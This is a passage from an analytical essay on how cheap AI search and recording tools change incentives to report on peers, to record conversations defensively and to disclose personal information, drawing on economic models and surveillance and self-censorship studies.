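Democratic governments also ask people to report one another. New York's transport authority developed the slogan "If You See Something, Say Something" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the US Department of Homeland Security took it nationwide in 2010. *If You See Something, Say Something* (Reeves, 2013) describes how the department's secretary, Janet Napolitano, appeared on screens at Walmart checkouts and asked shoppers to report anything suspicious. The campaign's videos showed examples of suspicious behavior, such as paying in cash, talking nervously on a phone and repeatedly checking a wristwatch.

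An invitation this broad raises p, because nearly everyone eventually does something on the list. In 2010, a shopper still had to be present to see it. Someone with a searchable archive of doorbell footage or messages could look through a whole year for nervous phone calls and would find some.

Other schemes reduce the risk or effort of reporting, which are part of V. A bill introduced in Congress in 2011 was meant to protect people from libel suits if they accused others of terrorism. Fitzpatrick found that the FBI was offering an online form for tips by 2005, which saved effort. Britain's benefit-fraud hotline assured callers that they didn't have to identify themselves, which made retaliation less likely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, New York City officials asked residents to report people who weren't wearing masks or keeping their distance, and thousands reported their neighbours within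 a couple of months, Bergemann told Knowable Magazine.

People don't always accept invitations to report on each other. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed a scheme called TIPS, which would have enlisted truck drivers, mail carriers and others whose work takes them past people's homes to report suspicious activity. Objections were so widespread that the administration quickly dropped it. These workers could have watched people on their normal rounds with almost no extra effort, and Americans seem to have understood that this would make them easy to monitor.

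Rewards raise V directly. Under American qui tam laws, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. In 2024 the US Justice Department started a pilot programme of whistleblower awards, similar to the Securities and Exchange Commission's long-standing and lucrative one (Anti-Corruption Report, *A Good Year for Whistleblowers*, 2025). A 2021 Texas law rewards people for turning in anyone who helped someone obtain an abortion, according to Knowable Magazine. People who call Crimestoppers, a tip line that pays for information, often say the money doesn't matter to them, though they might say so even if it did.

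Large rewards and cheap tools reinforce each other. Suppose a successful report would leave the watcher $10,000 better off after all the costs in V. At w = $500, a search pays only if the chance of finding something is above 5%, so the watcher needs some reason to suspect a particular person. At w = $1, the chance only has to be above one in 10,000, so it makes sense to search everyone. Qui tam has a partial safeguard in that the reward comes out of recovered money, so a false report earns nothing. But this doesn't protect the many people whose records the watcher searches along the way.

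Governments can also penalize people for staying silent. The Trump administration directed federal employees to report colleagues who continued to promote diversity initiatives. This is closer to the pressure to report in Spain before 1500 than to a poster at a checkout. If Bergemann is right, employees should more often name colleagues to please the authorities than to settle scores. Employees with a year of meeting transcripts could easily find colleagues to name.

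### Nine real cases and a hundred false ones

Suppose people run a detection tool over 10,000 conversations, ten of which contain a real violation. The tool has 90% recall, so it flags nine of the ten. It also mistakenly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless conversations, or about 100. Only nine of the roughly 109 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

Reducing false flags helps, but the reduction has to be large. If the tool flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, about ten of its 19 flags would still be false. For 90% of its flags to be real, it could flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,000.

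The same tool works much better on conversations that people already have good reason to suspect, as Nadia did. If 30 of 100 such conversations contain a real violation, the tool, with its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, flags 27 of the 30 and on average less than one of the other 70, for a precision of about 97%. The error rate would probably be higher in practice, because innocent conversations that arouse suspicion are also the ones most likely to confuse software. But the first result was poor mainly because somebody searched 10,000 conversations with no particular reason to suspect any of them, and cheap tools make such searches affordable.

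Hardly anyone involved would see that 8%. If 1,000 people each check ten conversations, about nine in ten of them get no flag at all. Most of the rest get a single flag, which looks like a discovery. They could remove many of the mistakes by rereading the conversations and dropping flags that are plainly wrong, but someone who already disliked the person in the conversation may not read very carefully.

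False flags also make searching look more worthwhile than it is. The base rate is 0.1%, so with V at $200 a search is worth at most 20 cents, too little to justify paying $1 for it. But the tool flags 1.09% of conversations. A search is worth $2.18 to someone who can use any flag, true or false, so a spiteful watcher has more reason to use an inaccurate tool than an honest watcher does.

Only the recipient can see the reports together. Suppose a complaints office can investigate 20 reports a month and used to receive 20, ten of them well founded. With the 109 flags added, it has 129 reports, 19 of them well founded, and still has time for only 20. If it can't tell which reports are well founded and picks at random, it will find about three real cases a month instead of ten.

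An office would choose which reports to investigate by looking at how serious the allegation was and how much effort had gone into the report, rather than at random. Effort used to be a fairly good sign, because people rarely spent an afternoon documenting a vague suspicion. When an AI assistant can document anything in a minute, a careful report no longer shows that its writer is serious. The office could also use AI to sort the reports, but its software would make mistakes too, possibly the same ones as the assistants used to write them.

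In the 1930s, German officials received thousands of denunciations, and investigations showed that many weren't worth pursuing even by Nazi rules. Bergemann quotes Hitler complaining of "a sea of denunciations and human meanness". The regime kept the system anyway. Bergemann explains that false reports are much less of a problem for a government that wants control than for one that wants the truth, because people who fear denunciation behave carefully whether or not the denunciations are accurate. American terrorism hotlines also collect many false leads, some from people who want revenge. Officials accept them because they think missing an attack would be far worse than sifting through bad tips. A school or a housing association has less reason to tolerate false reports, and may start ignoring reports from people it doesn't know.

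Bergemann told Knowable Magazine that false reporting spreads when authorities punish people after little investigation. Careful procedures discourage it, because a liar gains less if the accused is likely to be cleared. Fitzpatrick discusses the philosopher Judith Shklar's stronger claim that informing on someone in a democracy is a different act from informing under a dictatorship, because a decent legal system protects the innocent. Fitzpatrick doubts that this held for people accused of terrorism after 2001. Shklar's argument is weaker still for reports that never reach a legal system. A landlord who receives ten messages from a flatmate's AI assistant can decline to renew a lease without holding a hearing. Even a fair investigation takes up the accused person's time and does some harm to their reputation, which may be enough to satisfy a malicious accuser.

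### Victims who already know

So far the extra reports have mostly been a nuisance or worse, but authorities depend on reports. They learn of crimes and misconduct most often from ordinary people, according to *How Social Influence Affects Reporting* (2024). Too few reports can do as much harm as too many. The US Justice Department estimates that about half of violent crimes go unreported. Bergemann thinks sexual abuse in the Catholic Church stayed hidden for so long partly because people reported it to the Church rather than the police.

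A victim's position in the model is quite different from Tom's. A woman whose supervisor harasses her doesn't need to search for anything because she was there, so p is 1 and w is close to zero. If she stays silent, it is because of V, and often because she expects nobody to believe her. Suppose, crudely, that stopping him would be worth $5,000 to her, and that effort, retaliation and lost friendships at work would cost her $1,100. She will report him only if she thinks her employer is more than 22% likely to act. Because it is her word against his, she may well think the chance is lower than that.

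Evidence can raise that chance. Harassment and fraud often consist of many small acts, each of which the person responsible can explain away. One late-night message from a supervisor to an employee proves little, but sixty in date order, with her replies asking him to stop, are much harder to dismiss. An assistant can collect them from her own phone in minutes. The relative of an elderly man who has been sending money to a swindler could compile the promises and payments in the same way. Neither has to search anyone else's private conversations at random, and because both start with strong grounds for suspicion, the tool will raise few false flags.

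Colleagues don't always supply this evidence. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, nearly 3,000 of about 40,000 respondents said they knew of wrongdoing by a colleague. Bergemann and a co-author found that members of more cohesive work groups were less likely to report one another but more likely to report outsiders. A newcomer harassed by a popular member of a close team may find that everyone who saw it stays loyal to him, but she can still use her messages and recordings as evidence without their help.

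A full record can also help the accused. If the flatmate's ten messages make someone look like a bully, the other 3,990 may show months of friendly teasing on both sides. But the accused has to know about the accusation, have access to the whole chat and find a recipient willing to read it. The person making the report chooses which messages to send, and it is hard to tell from those messages alone whether the pattern they show is real.

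The victim's report also competes with everyone else's. The complaints office has 129 reports and time to investigate 20, so if it picks at random, each report has a less than 16% chance of being investigated. That is below the 22% she needed, so she would again say nothing, even though she now has better evidence.

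## Why one person's monitoring leads others to monitor or disclose

People's decisions to monitor others or disclose their own records depend partly on what others do. A person who thinks a colleague is recording their conversations may start recording too, in self-defence. When some people share their records to prove they have nothing to hide, anyone who doesn't may look suspicious.

### Defensive recording

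Ruth and Omar run a café together and settle most of their business by phone. Either could have an AI notetaker transcribe the calls. If neither does, they talk freely, which is worth 3 to each of them. If only Ruth records, she can quote the transcript in any later dispute while Omar has to rely on memory, so she gets 4 and he gets 1. If both record, neither has an advantage and both talk guardedly, which is worth 2 to each. The table gives Ruth's payoff first.

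| | Omar doesn't record | Omar records |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth doesn't record | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ruth records | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Recording gets Ruth 4 instead of 3 if Omar doesn't record, and 2 instead of 1 if he does. She therefore records whatever she expects him to do, and so does he, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from Omar doesn't help, because Ruth does better by recording even if she believes him. The effort involved used to protect them, because recording gains each of them only 1, and typing up an hour's call was probably more trouble than that was worth.

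The trap disappears if recording is visible and resented. Suppose the notetaker announces itself, and whoever uses it loses 1.5 in goodwill. If Omar isn't recording, Ruth now gets 2.5 by recording and 3 by not recording; if he is, she gets 0.5 by recording and 1 by not recording. The same is true for Omar, so neither records. But people may not resent a recording much if they are making one themselves. If only a lone recorder loses goodwill, Ruth is better off recording only if Omar does. With these figures, she should record if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is recording, so a rumour could be enough to start them both recording. Trust therefore matters in this version of the game, though it didn't in the original.

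Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose each of them refrains until they catch the other recording, then records every call. If Omar would notice at once, Ruth gains 1 on the call she secretly records and loses 1 on every later call. Secretly recording is worthwhile for her only if the chance of another call is below 50% after each one. If the chance is 90%, she should refrain even if Omar would notice only one secret recording in nine. He might notice even fewer if the software runs silently on her own laptop.

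They could also agree to ban recording. The ban works if the penalty times the chance of getting caught is more than 1, so if Omar would catch one recording in five, the penalty has to exceed 5. Or they could keep one transcript that both can read and correct. Neither could then gain an advantage by recording, but both would still be careful what they say, so a shared transcript suits a call about the rent better than a chat about the staff.

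### How silence comes to look bad

In unravelling, voluntary disclosure by some people makes others' silence look bad, until nearly everyone discloses. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the legal scholar Scott Peppet explains this with a crate that holds up to 100 oranges, which the buyer can't open before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too, and so on down to the seller with one.

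Peppet credits the theory to separate work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both published in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If disclosure costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the customer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything hidden is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

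The same reasoning applies to people, such as tenants. Suppose tenants' reliability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Landlords judge tenants who disclose their reliability by their actual score, and assume everyone else has the average score of those who stay silent. If nobody discloses, that average is 50, so everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. The average of the silent then falls to 25, so everyone above 25 discloses, and so on until hardly anyone stays silent.

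If disclosure costs c, the process stops earlier. Let t be the quality below which people stay silent. The silent average t/2, and someone exactly at t must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

When the cost of disclosing falls from 20 to 2, the cutoff below which people stay silent falls from 40 to 4. The silent group shrinks from 40% of people to 4%, and landlords' opinion of that group drops from 20 to 2.

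Everyone in this model chooses freely, but many of those who disclose would prefer that nobody could. If nobody could, landlords would treat everyone as a 50. When disclosure is possible at a cost of 2, a tenant of quality 30 discloses and ends up with 28, because silence would get her only 2. Everyone between 4 and 52, or 48% of people, likewise discloses and ends up with less than 50. This is why Peppet thinks privacy scholars put too much faith in giving people control over their own information, which a landlord can simply ask them to disclose.

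### Locations, phones and character references

Peppet asks how suspicious a person would look for refusing a spouse's proposal that they track each other's location by phone. Sharing a location and giving a partner a phone's passcode both take almost no effort, so c is close to zero for each. Once one partner offers a passcode, the other finds it harder to decline. But sharing a passcode also exposes the messages of everyone who has written to the phone's owner, without their consent.

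Couples don't fit the model perfectly. An insurer with thousands of customers can work out how drivers who don't disclose compare with the rest. A woman whose boyfriend won't share his passcode is judging only one person, and she knows a lot about him besides his refusal. She may conclude that he is hiding something, or that he has always been private.

Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified bank, health, education and criminal records that its owner could share with one click. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) updates the idea for AI assistants. People already give assistants access to their accounts and medical records to get better help, and some wear devices that record their whole day. The essay argues that an assistant with enough access could write a character reference attesting that its user is reliable at work, committed as a friend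 or partner, and honest about money. The first references would cover small matters, such as whether a dating profile is accurate. People with good references would show them off, and everyone else would come under pressure to provide one too.

A reference from an AI assistant could be easier to share than a prospectus of personal records because it gives the recipient only a conclusion. A man who would never let a date read his messages might let his assistant tell her that he is kind. But to support that claim, the assistant has to read far more than she would have asked to see.

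AI Frontiers argues that two obstacles have prevented this so far: disclosure takes effort, and much of what people say about themselves is hard to check. Where both obstacles are small, disclosure has spread. More than 21 million American drivers share driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40%, and Zhima Credit, an opt-in Chinese scoring service, claims over 700 million users. The essay also cites FICO credit scores, a weaker example because lenders report borrowers' payment records whether or not the borrowers volunteer them.

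The driving data are good evidence of growth in monitoring, but not of complete unravelling. When Peppet wrote, the insurer Progressive had enrolled roughly 10,000 customers in its monitoring programme. Even 21 million is a small minority of American drivers, although driving data are cheap to collect and hard to fake. Most unmonitored drivers pay more than a safe driver with a monitor would, but they can still buy insurance.

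### Whether observers can believe a reference

AI has made disclosure easier, but it's less clear that it has made disclosure credible. Milgrom's result requires the observer to notice when something is missing. A user could keep the assistant away from arguments, carry a second phone, or ask three assistants for references and send only the best. AI Frontiers predicts that recipients will give more weight to references based on fuller access, which would push people to grant it, but only if recipients could tell how full the access was. An assistant can also be wrong about its user, just as it can mistake a joke in a transcript for a threat.

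For silence to suggest the worst, observers also have to agree on what counts as good. Every insurer prefers a driver who brakes gently. But a reference describing someone's politics would please some potential partners and put off others, so leaving politics out isn't clearly a bad sign. References about punctuality or unpaid rent therefore seem more likely to spread than references about character as a whole.

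### Whether observers hold silence against people

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could show it to another. The informed players showed good news but hid bad news, although theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything. Hiding bad news could benefit them because many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the informed players accurately predicted this lack of scepticism, and the more they expected to benefit from hiding bad news, the more they hid.

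By contrast, *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton, reports seven experiments in which people thought less of those who chose to withhold personal information, mainly because they trusted them less. In one experiment, which Vedantam (2016) described on American radio, people chose between two possible dates, one who had declined to say whether they had ever hidden a sexually transmitted disease from a partner and one who had answered. Across the studies, observers rated people who admitted even questionable behaviour above people who hid it, which the people hiding it did not expect.

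These findings probably differ because people easily overlook information that nobody mentions but notice when someone refuses to answer. If so, a husband who never offers his wife his passcode may keep her trust, but he may lose much of it if he refuses when she asks. In that case, much of the harm comes from the request, which is easier to make when other couples already share their passcodes.

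*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2014) describes an experiment without an observer. Participants played workers with different productivities, in groups of six. Workers could pay a fee to reveal their productivity and receive a wage equal to it. The rest automatically received the average productivity of everyone who hid, so silence always counted against them, as the theory assumes.

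Unravelling was still incomplete. In *Privacy and Economics*, Benndorf reports that workers revealed 41% of the time when the instructions used neutral language, compared with the 50% that theory predicted. In the version with the strongest pressure to reveal, they did so 62% of the time, compared with a predicted 83%. Nearly all the most productive workers revealed. The shortfall was greatest among the second least productive, only 35% of whom revealed. They had to work out that everyone more productive would reveal, which takes several steps of reasoning, and revealing would have gained them only 24 units on a wage of over 300. When a later experiment cut the fee to almost nothing, unravelling increased sharply, as the formula predicts.

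### Whether people value privacy for its own sake

In another version of the experiment, Benndorf and colleagues called productivity "health" and revealing it "buying a health certificate". Revelation fell to about 36%, although the productivity number was still arbitrary and unrelated to anyone's real health. Some people seem to dislike disclosing anything that sounds private, even when disclosing it would earn them money.

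Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated this taste for privacy from the fear of losing money by disclosing. On average, the taste was worth only $0.14 to $2.37 for each demographic fact, but it varied greatly between people. This variation can change what others can infer when someone doesn't disclose. In Lin's example, if enough safe drivers particularly dislike sharing their location, an insurer can't assume that a driver who refuses a monitor is dangerous.

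In another of Benndorf's experiments, about five in six participants sold personal data to a large German company, some for as little as €5. About one in six persistently refused, and in one version turned down as much as €50. A minority of that size can protect many other people. Suppose a share f of people stay silent whatever their quality, and are of average quality on the whole. Disclosure is free, and everyone else discloses only if their quality is above the average of all who stay silent. The total share who stay silent is then √f.

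| Share who would never disclose | Total share who stay silent | Observers' rating of the silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 41 |
| 17% (one in six) | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 22% | 18 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

If one in six people refuse to disclose on principle, 41% stay silent, even though disclosing takes no money or effort. The others who stay silent have something to hide and can pass as people of principle. Peppet describes a real case in which principle may have had this effect. In a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to American colleges, when many colleges had made scores from the SAT entrance exam optional, women and African Americans were more likely to withhold respectable scores. The researchers suggest that both groups saw the test as unfair.

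The same arithmetic applies to people who have nothing to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye (1985) with showing that unravelling is incomplete when observers can't tell whether a silent person is withholding information or has none. Defensive recording can speed up unravelling by reducing that uncertainty. If half of all people record their calls, someone who can't produce a recording of a disputed conversation may just not have made one. If 99% record, hardly anyone will believe that, and the rating of people who stay silent falls from 41 to 9.

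People may respond by not creating records. Schudy and Utikal (2017), in *Does Imperfect Data Privacy Stop People from Collecting Personal Data?*, offered participants information about themselves, similar to a medical test result. Nearly everyone took it when it would stay private, and nearly as many did when it might leak, but fewer took it when they would automatically have to share it. If partners and landlords come to expect AI references, some people may therefore keep assistants out of their private lives and go without their help.

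### Rules against using what people disclose

AI Frontiers argues that privacy laws can't prevent unravelling because they don't stop people from volunteering information. Peppet agrees that forbidding questions isn't enough. Even if employers can't ask women whether they plan to have children, women who don't plan to can still say so, and employers may draw conclusions about those who say nothing. Forbidding people to disclose facts about themselves would be hard to reconcile with free speech.

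Peppet sees more promise in forbidding decision-makers to use the information, however they got it. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from using genetic information, so a customer with good genetic test results gains nothing by sharing them. A similar law could stop landlords from considering AI character references. It would be much harder to enforce against a boyfriend who draws conclusions from his girlfriend's refusal to share her location.

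## What studies show about surveillance and self-censorship

Ruth and Omar's game was based on the assumptions that recording would make them talk guardedly and that guarded calls would be worth less to both. Researchers have tested assumptions like these mainly with governments and companies as the watchers, and much less often with friends or colleagues. The reasons people hold back partly determine how far the results apply to a café or a shared flat.

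### Fear of punishment and the wish to fit in

In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained the chilling effect as a form of deterrence. Nobody can be certain what a vague law covers or what a court will decide, so someone with a legal article to publish may drop it because of a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit. Schauer called the theory "at bottom, just a branch of decision theory", as the legal scholar Jonathon Penney notes in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). In this theory, the speaker compares the value of speaking with the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Daniel Solove later extended the idea to surveillance, where people may fear a loss of privacy rather than a court case.

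Penney agrees that uncertainty matters but thinks that people who are unsure how to act do what they believe others would do or approve of, and that an observer gives them more reason to. Penney's evidence includes a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a stationary point of light had moved. People who were alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a similar distance without being threatened, and they stuck to it when Sherif later tested them alone. Conformity can therefore change what people say as well as how much they say, and counting missing posts or unanswered questions would measure only the change in how much they say.

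The theories make different predictions about peers. Suppose a landlord raises the rent for four flatmates. Three complain angrily in the group chat, but the fourth, Leo, thinks the increase is fair. They then learn that an AI assistant can find every message about the rent, and that the landlord may see the results. If people hold back mainly because they fear punishment, the three should tone down their complaints, while Leo, who has nothing to fear from the landlord, can say what he thinks. If people hold back mainly to fit in, the three should keep complaining, because their friends expect it, and Leo should stay quiet or grumble along with them.

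The two explanations are harder to tell apart if Leo counts his flatmates' annoyance as a punishment. But if his flatmates credibly promise not to pass anything on, his fear of punishment should ease because they can do less to him, while his wish to fit in should remain because they would still know what he had written and could think less of him for it. Penney doesn't treat the two explanations as exclusive, and expects both to operate when a threat is aimed at a particular person.

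### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet users' communications on a vast scale. The programmes were already running, so the main change that month was that the public knew about them. Researchers could therefore compare how people behaved before and after the news.

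A 2016 study by Penney compared traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics before and after the leaks. The data covered more than 81 million page views, and traffic fell significantly, according to a review of the research by Festic, Büchi and colleagues in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). This kind of study checks whether traffic departed from its earlier trend, but it can't separate the effect of the leaks from that of other events around the same time. For example, terrorism was in the news after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, and reading about it might have dropped off by the summer anyway. Penney's later *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* puts the number of people chilled at "tens of millions of people, maybe more", but the study counted page views, and one reader can account for many of them.

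Marthews and Tucker's study of Google searches in 41 countries has a stronger design because it included neutral search terms as well as sensitive and embarrassing ones. If people had simply used Google less that summer, the neutral searches would have fallen too. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with a government fell by about 4%, as Penney reports. Some of those searches probably moved to other search engines, since Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, which promises more privacy, jumped in the same month.

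Searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Fear of the government doesn't explain this very well, since the NSA presumably had little interest in anyone's embarrassing questions. People may have felt generally exposed, or wondered what their friends and family would say if the searches came out.

Other events had less effect. When a German law against hate speech on social media took effect, Maaß and colleagues examined more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages run by political parties and news outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but they found no other sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect, and found no direct effect on what they expressed. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded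 by protecting their privacy, which was associated with more political activity.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) cites contrary evidence from a study of Twitter. After the law passed, Hong Kong users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics. A survey could easily miss these users, since someone frightened enough to delete an account may not answer questions about politics either.

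### Experiments in Switzerland and Kazakhstan

Experiments avoid the problem of coincidental events by randomly assigning who is reminded of surveillance. Festic and colleagues ran one in September and October 2023 with 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, who thought they were in a study of online news. Every three days for six weeks, 19 times in total, participants saw a notification and read a short article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some American states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use their data.

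Participants then rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked them to search for information about it and paste in a link. For some topics, participants were also asked a personal question, such as whether they'd had a Covid-19 vaccine. They could decline either request by saying they didn't feel comfortable.

The surveillance version lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds ratio was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it. At these ratios, if half of the participants would have searched after the ordinary version, about 47% would search after the surveillance version, and if 90% would have answered the personal question, about 87% still would.

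These effects are small. Women rated their comfort with sharing opinions 0.36 points lower than men did, a gap twice the size of the articles' effect. Average comfort rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, perhaps because people got used to the questions.

It is also unclear whether participants held back because they felt watched. The surveillance versions raised their sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on another five-point scale, possibly because it was already high, at about 3.7. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. The articles also gave people concrete reasons for caution, such as the idea that an app's data could expose someone who had an abortion, so some participants may have been responding to a danger they had just learned about.

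Festic and colleagues also compared participants who, by chance, saw more surveillance articles with those who saw fewer. Those who saw more were clearly less comfortable with searching, but not clearly less comfortable with sharing opinions or disclosing information. The comparison was too weak to show whether this was because the effect soon wears off. Participants' totals were much alike, since someone who answered all 19 times would usually have seen between 11 and 15 surveillance articles. If each article had only a momentary effect, people who saw only surveillance articles would average 0.17 points less comfort with sharing opinions than people who saw none. The researchers estimated that gap at 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.26, so the true gap could be zero or several times 0.17.

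The effect also varied between individuals, plausibly from a fall of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. Some people may resent surveillance enough to speak more freely. In focus groups with 33 of the participants, many said the experiment reflected their everyday behavior, and some said they held back less in the experiment than outside it because they trusted the university. If so, the experiment's results would be an underestimate. But the researchers had just shown them their personal results, and if Penney is right about conformity, people in a discussion group about self-censorship may tend to agree that they censor themselves.

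A survey in Kazakhstan measured whether people actually refused to answer questions. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, recruited 5,025 people through social media advertisements in November 2023, less than two years after mass protests in which hundreds of people died. Some participants read a standard introduction, some also read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, and others read an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential. Participants then said whether they thought four things were justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could also choose "prefer not to answer".

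The reminder raised refusals on the three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points and did not change refusals on the question about working hours. Most of the effect came from the question about protests, which about 71% of people answered without the reminder and 67% with it. The change on the sanctions question was too small to distinguish from chance.

The reminder mainly affected people who followed foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that people who follow foreign media know better which opinions are dangerous. But they were also more willing to answer without the reminder, so they had more answers to withhold. Some of the others may already have been refusing every question that worried them. The effect did not differ significantly by education.

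The assurance of encryption had no measurable effect, so a promise of privacy may not be enough to undo self-censorship. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Participants may also have doubted the promise, since in 2019 the Kazakh government made people install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Leo would have better grounds to judge a promise from his flatmates, whose past behaviour he knows.

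Knowing more about data collection doesn't necessarily make people hold back. According to a review by Festic and colleagues, Stubenvoll and Binder gave 500 mostly female Austrian students different kinds of information about privacy, and none of it significantly changed their behaviour. Students who learned facts about data collection even held back less over time. The Swiss articles may have had more effect because they described people who were afraid.

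### When friends are the audience

There is less evidence about monitoring by peers. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) reports a March 2014 survey in which 1,212 American internet users said how they would respond to several hypothetical threats. These were a vague law against cyberbullying, surveillance by the government or by an internet company, a legal notice about something they had posted, and a friend's Facebook post that mentioned getting such a notice. A dash in the table means that no figure was reported for that combination.

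| Imagined threat | Less likely to speak about certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| Friend's legal notice | – | 76% | 77% |
| Cyberbullying law | 39% | 69% | – |
| Company surveillance | – | 61% | 65% |

In this survey, hearing about a friend's notice made almost as many people careful as government surveillance did. The friend wasn't watching anyone, so the result concerns news of a threat rather than peer monitoring. But if people respond to reports in the same way, one flatmate's lost lease could silence friends whom nobody has reported.

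Answers about hypothetical surveillance probably overstate its effect on behavior. In the survey, 78% of people said that government surveillance would make them more careful about their searches, but Marthews and Tucker found that the most sensitive searches fell by only about 4% when people learned of real surveillance. These figures are compatible, since people can be careful without giving up a search, but someone who says they would be "more careful" may change very little about what they do.

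In a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users, 42% said they had changed their behaviour on Facebook because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of over 87 million users. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* treats this as evidence of a substantial chilling effect, but the figure includes the 19% who changed their privacy settings, which could have made them more willing to post.

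In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet to avoid being isolated by their peers. Their opinion then seems even rarer than it is, so more of the people who share it keep quiet too, an effect she called the "spiral of silence". For a 2014 report, Hampton and colleagues asked 1,801 American adults how willing they were to discuss the NSA revelations. Respondents were more willing to discuss them in person than on social media, and those who thought they held a minority opinion were less willing to discuss them in any setting. If people are more willing to talk in person partly because nobody keeps a record, AI notetakers could make them less willing.

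Government surveillance may also suppress speech partly through people's sense of what their peers think. In a 2016 experiment using Facebook, which Penney describes, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that their online activity could be monitored. The reminder discouraged people from expressing political opinions they believed were outside the mainstream. If they had feared only the government, the effect should have depended on what the government thought of their opinions rather than on how many other people shared them.

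Das and Kramer (2013) used Facebook's own data to study the behaviour of 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% censored themselves by editing at least one post, according to Marder, Joinson and colleagues (2016), in *The extended 'chilling' effect of Facebook*. Users need not have done this often, because a 7% chance each day would be enough to produce that figure if every user had the same chance. Some of the edits may also have had nothing to do with what friends would think.

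Users whose friends belonged to more distinct groups censored themselves more, which is better evidence that the audience matters. Someone whose Facebook friends include a grandmother, a boss and old schoolmates has to satisfy all of them at once. Marwick and danah boyd argue that people in this position post only what the broadest group will find inoffensive. An AI assistant that can search a private chat could have a similar effect, because people would have to write for anyone who might later see the results.

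Marder and colleagues looked for the same caution offline. They interviewed 28 students aged 19 to 22 at a British university, all of whom knew that what they did offline could end up on Facebook. A student they call Harry described hiding a cigarette behind his back so that his parents wouldn't see it in a photo. Another, Shelly, had a jealous boyfriend and watched how close she stood to other men whenever a camera came out. Others asked their friends not to upload or tag pictures. Most of these changes lasted only while the camera was out. Harry, for example, didn't give up smoking.

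The researchers also ran an experiment with 80 male students. A researcher posing as a market researcher described a free trip to either a theme park or an adult entertainment club. Half of the men in each group saw photos from an earlier trip on a mocked-up Facebook page and heard that the company might tag them in pictures. The others saw the same photos on a plain background. All the men then said how likely they were to go and how much they would want to be paid to go. The Facebook condition made no significant difference to the theme park group's score, which combined the two answers, but it significantly raised the score of the men offered the club, which the researchers took as a sign of reluctance.

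This experiment is weak evidence. Each of the four groups had only 20 men, the researchers assigned them in sequence rather than at random, and the men stated intentions rather than making a binding choice. The score multiplied the payment a man wanted by his likelihood of going, so someone who refused to go because of Facebook would have scored low, as if he were hardly reluctant. The published averages for the club, 5.34 with Facebook and −1.86 without, also seem to have misplaced decimal points. Standardised scores must average zero across all 80 men, which these do only if the figures are 0.53 and −0.19.

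*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a survey of 898 Swiss internet users. People who noticed more data collection by companies and the state reported holding back more, as did people who expected more harm from what they did online. These links were no weaker among people who felt a social expectation to take part online, or a personal need to. If self-censorship came mainly from the wish to fit in, having friends who expect comments on their posts should help people overcome their worries about surveillance. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't rule out that cautious people simply notice data collection more.

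### What better detection does to dissent

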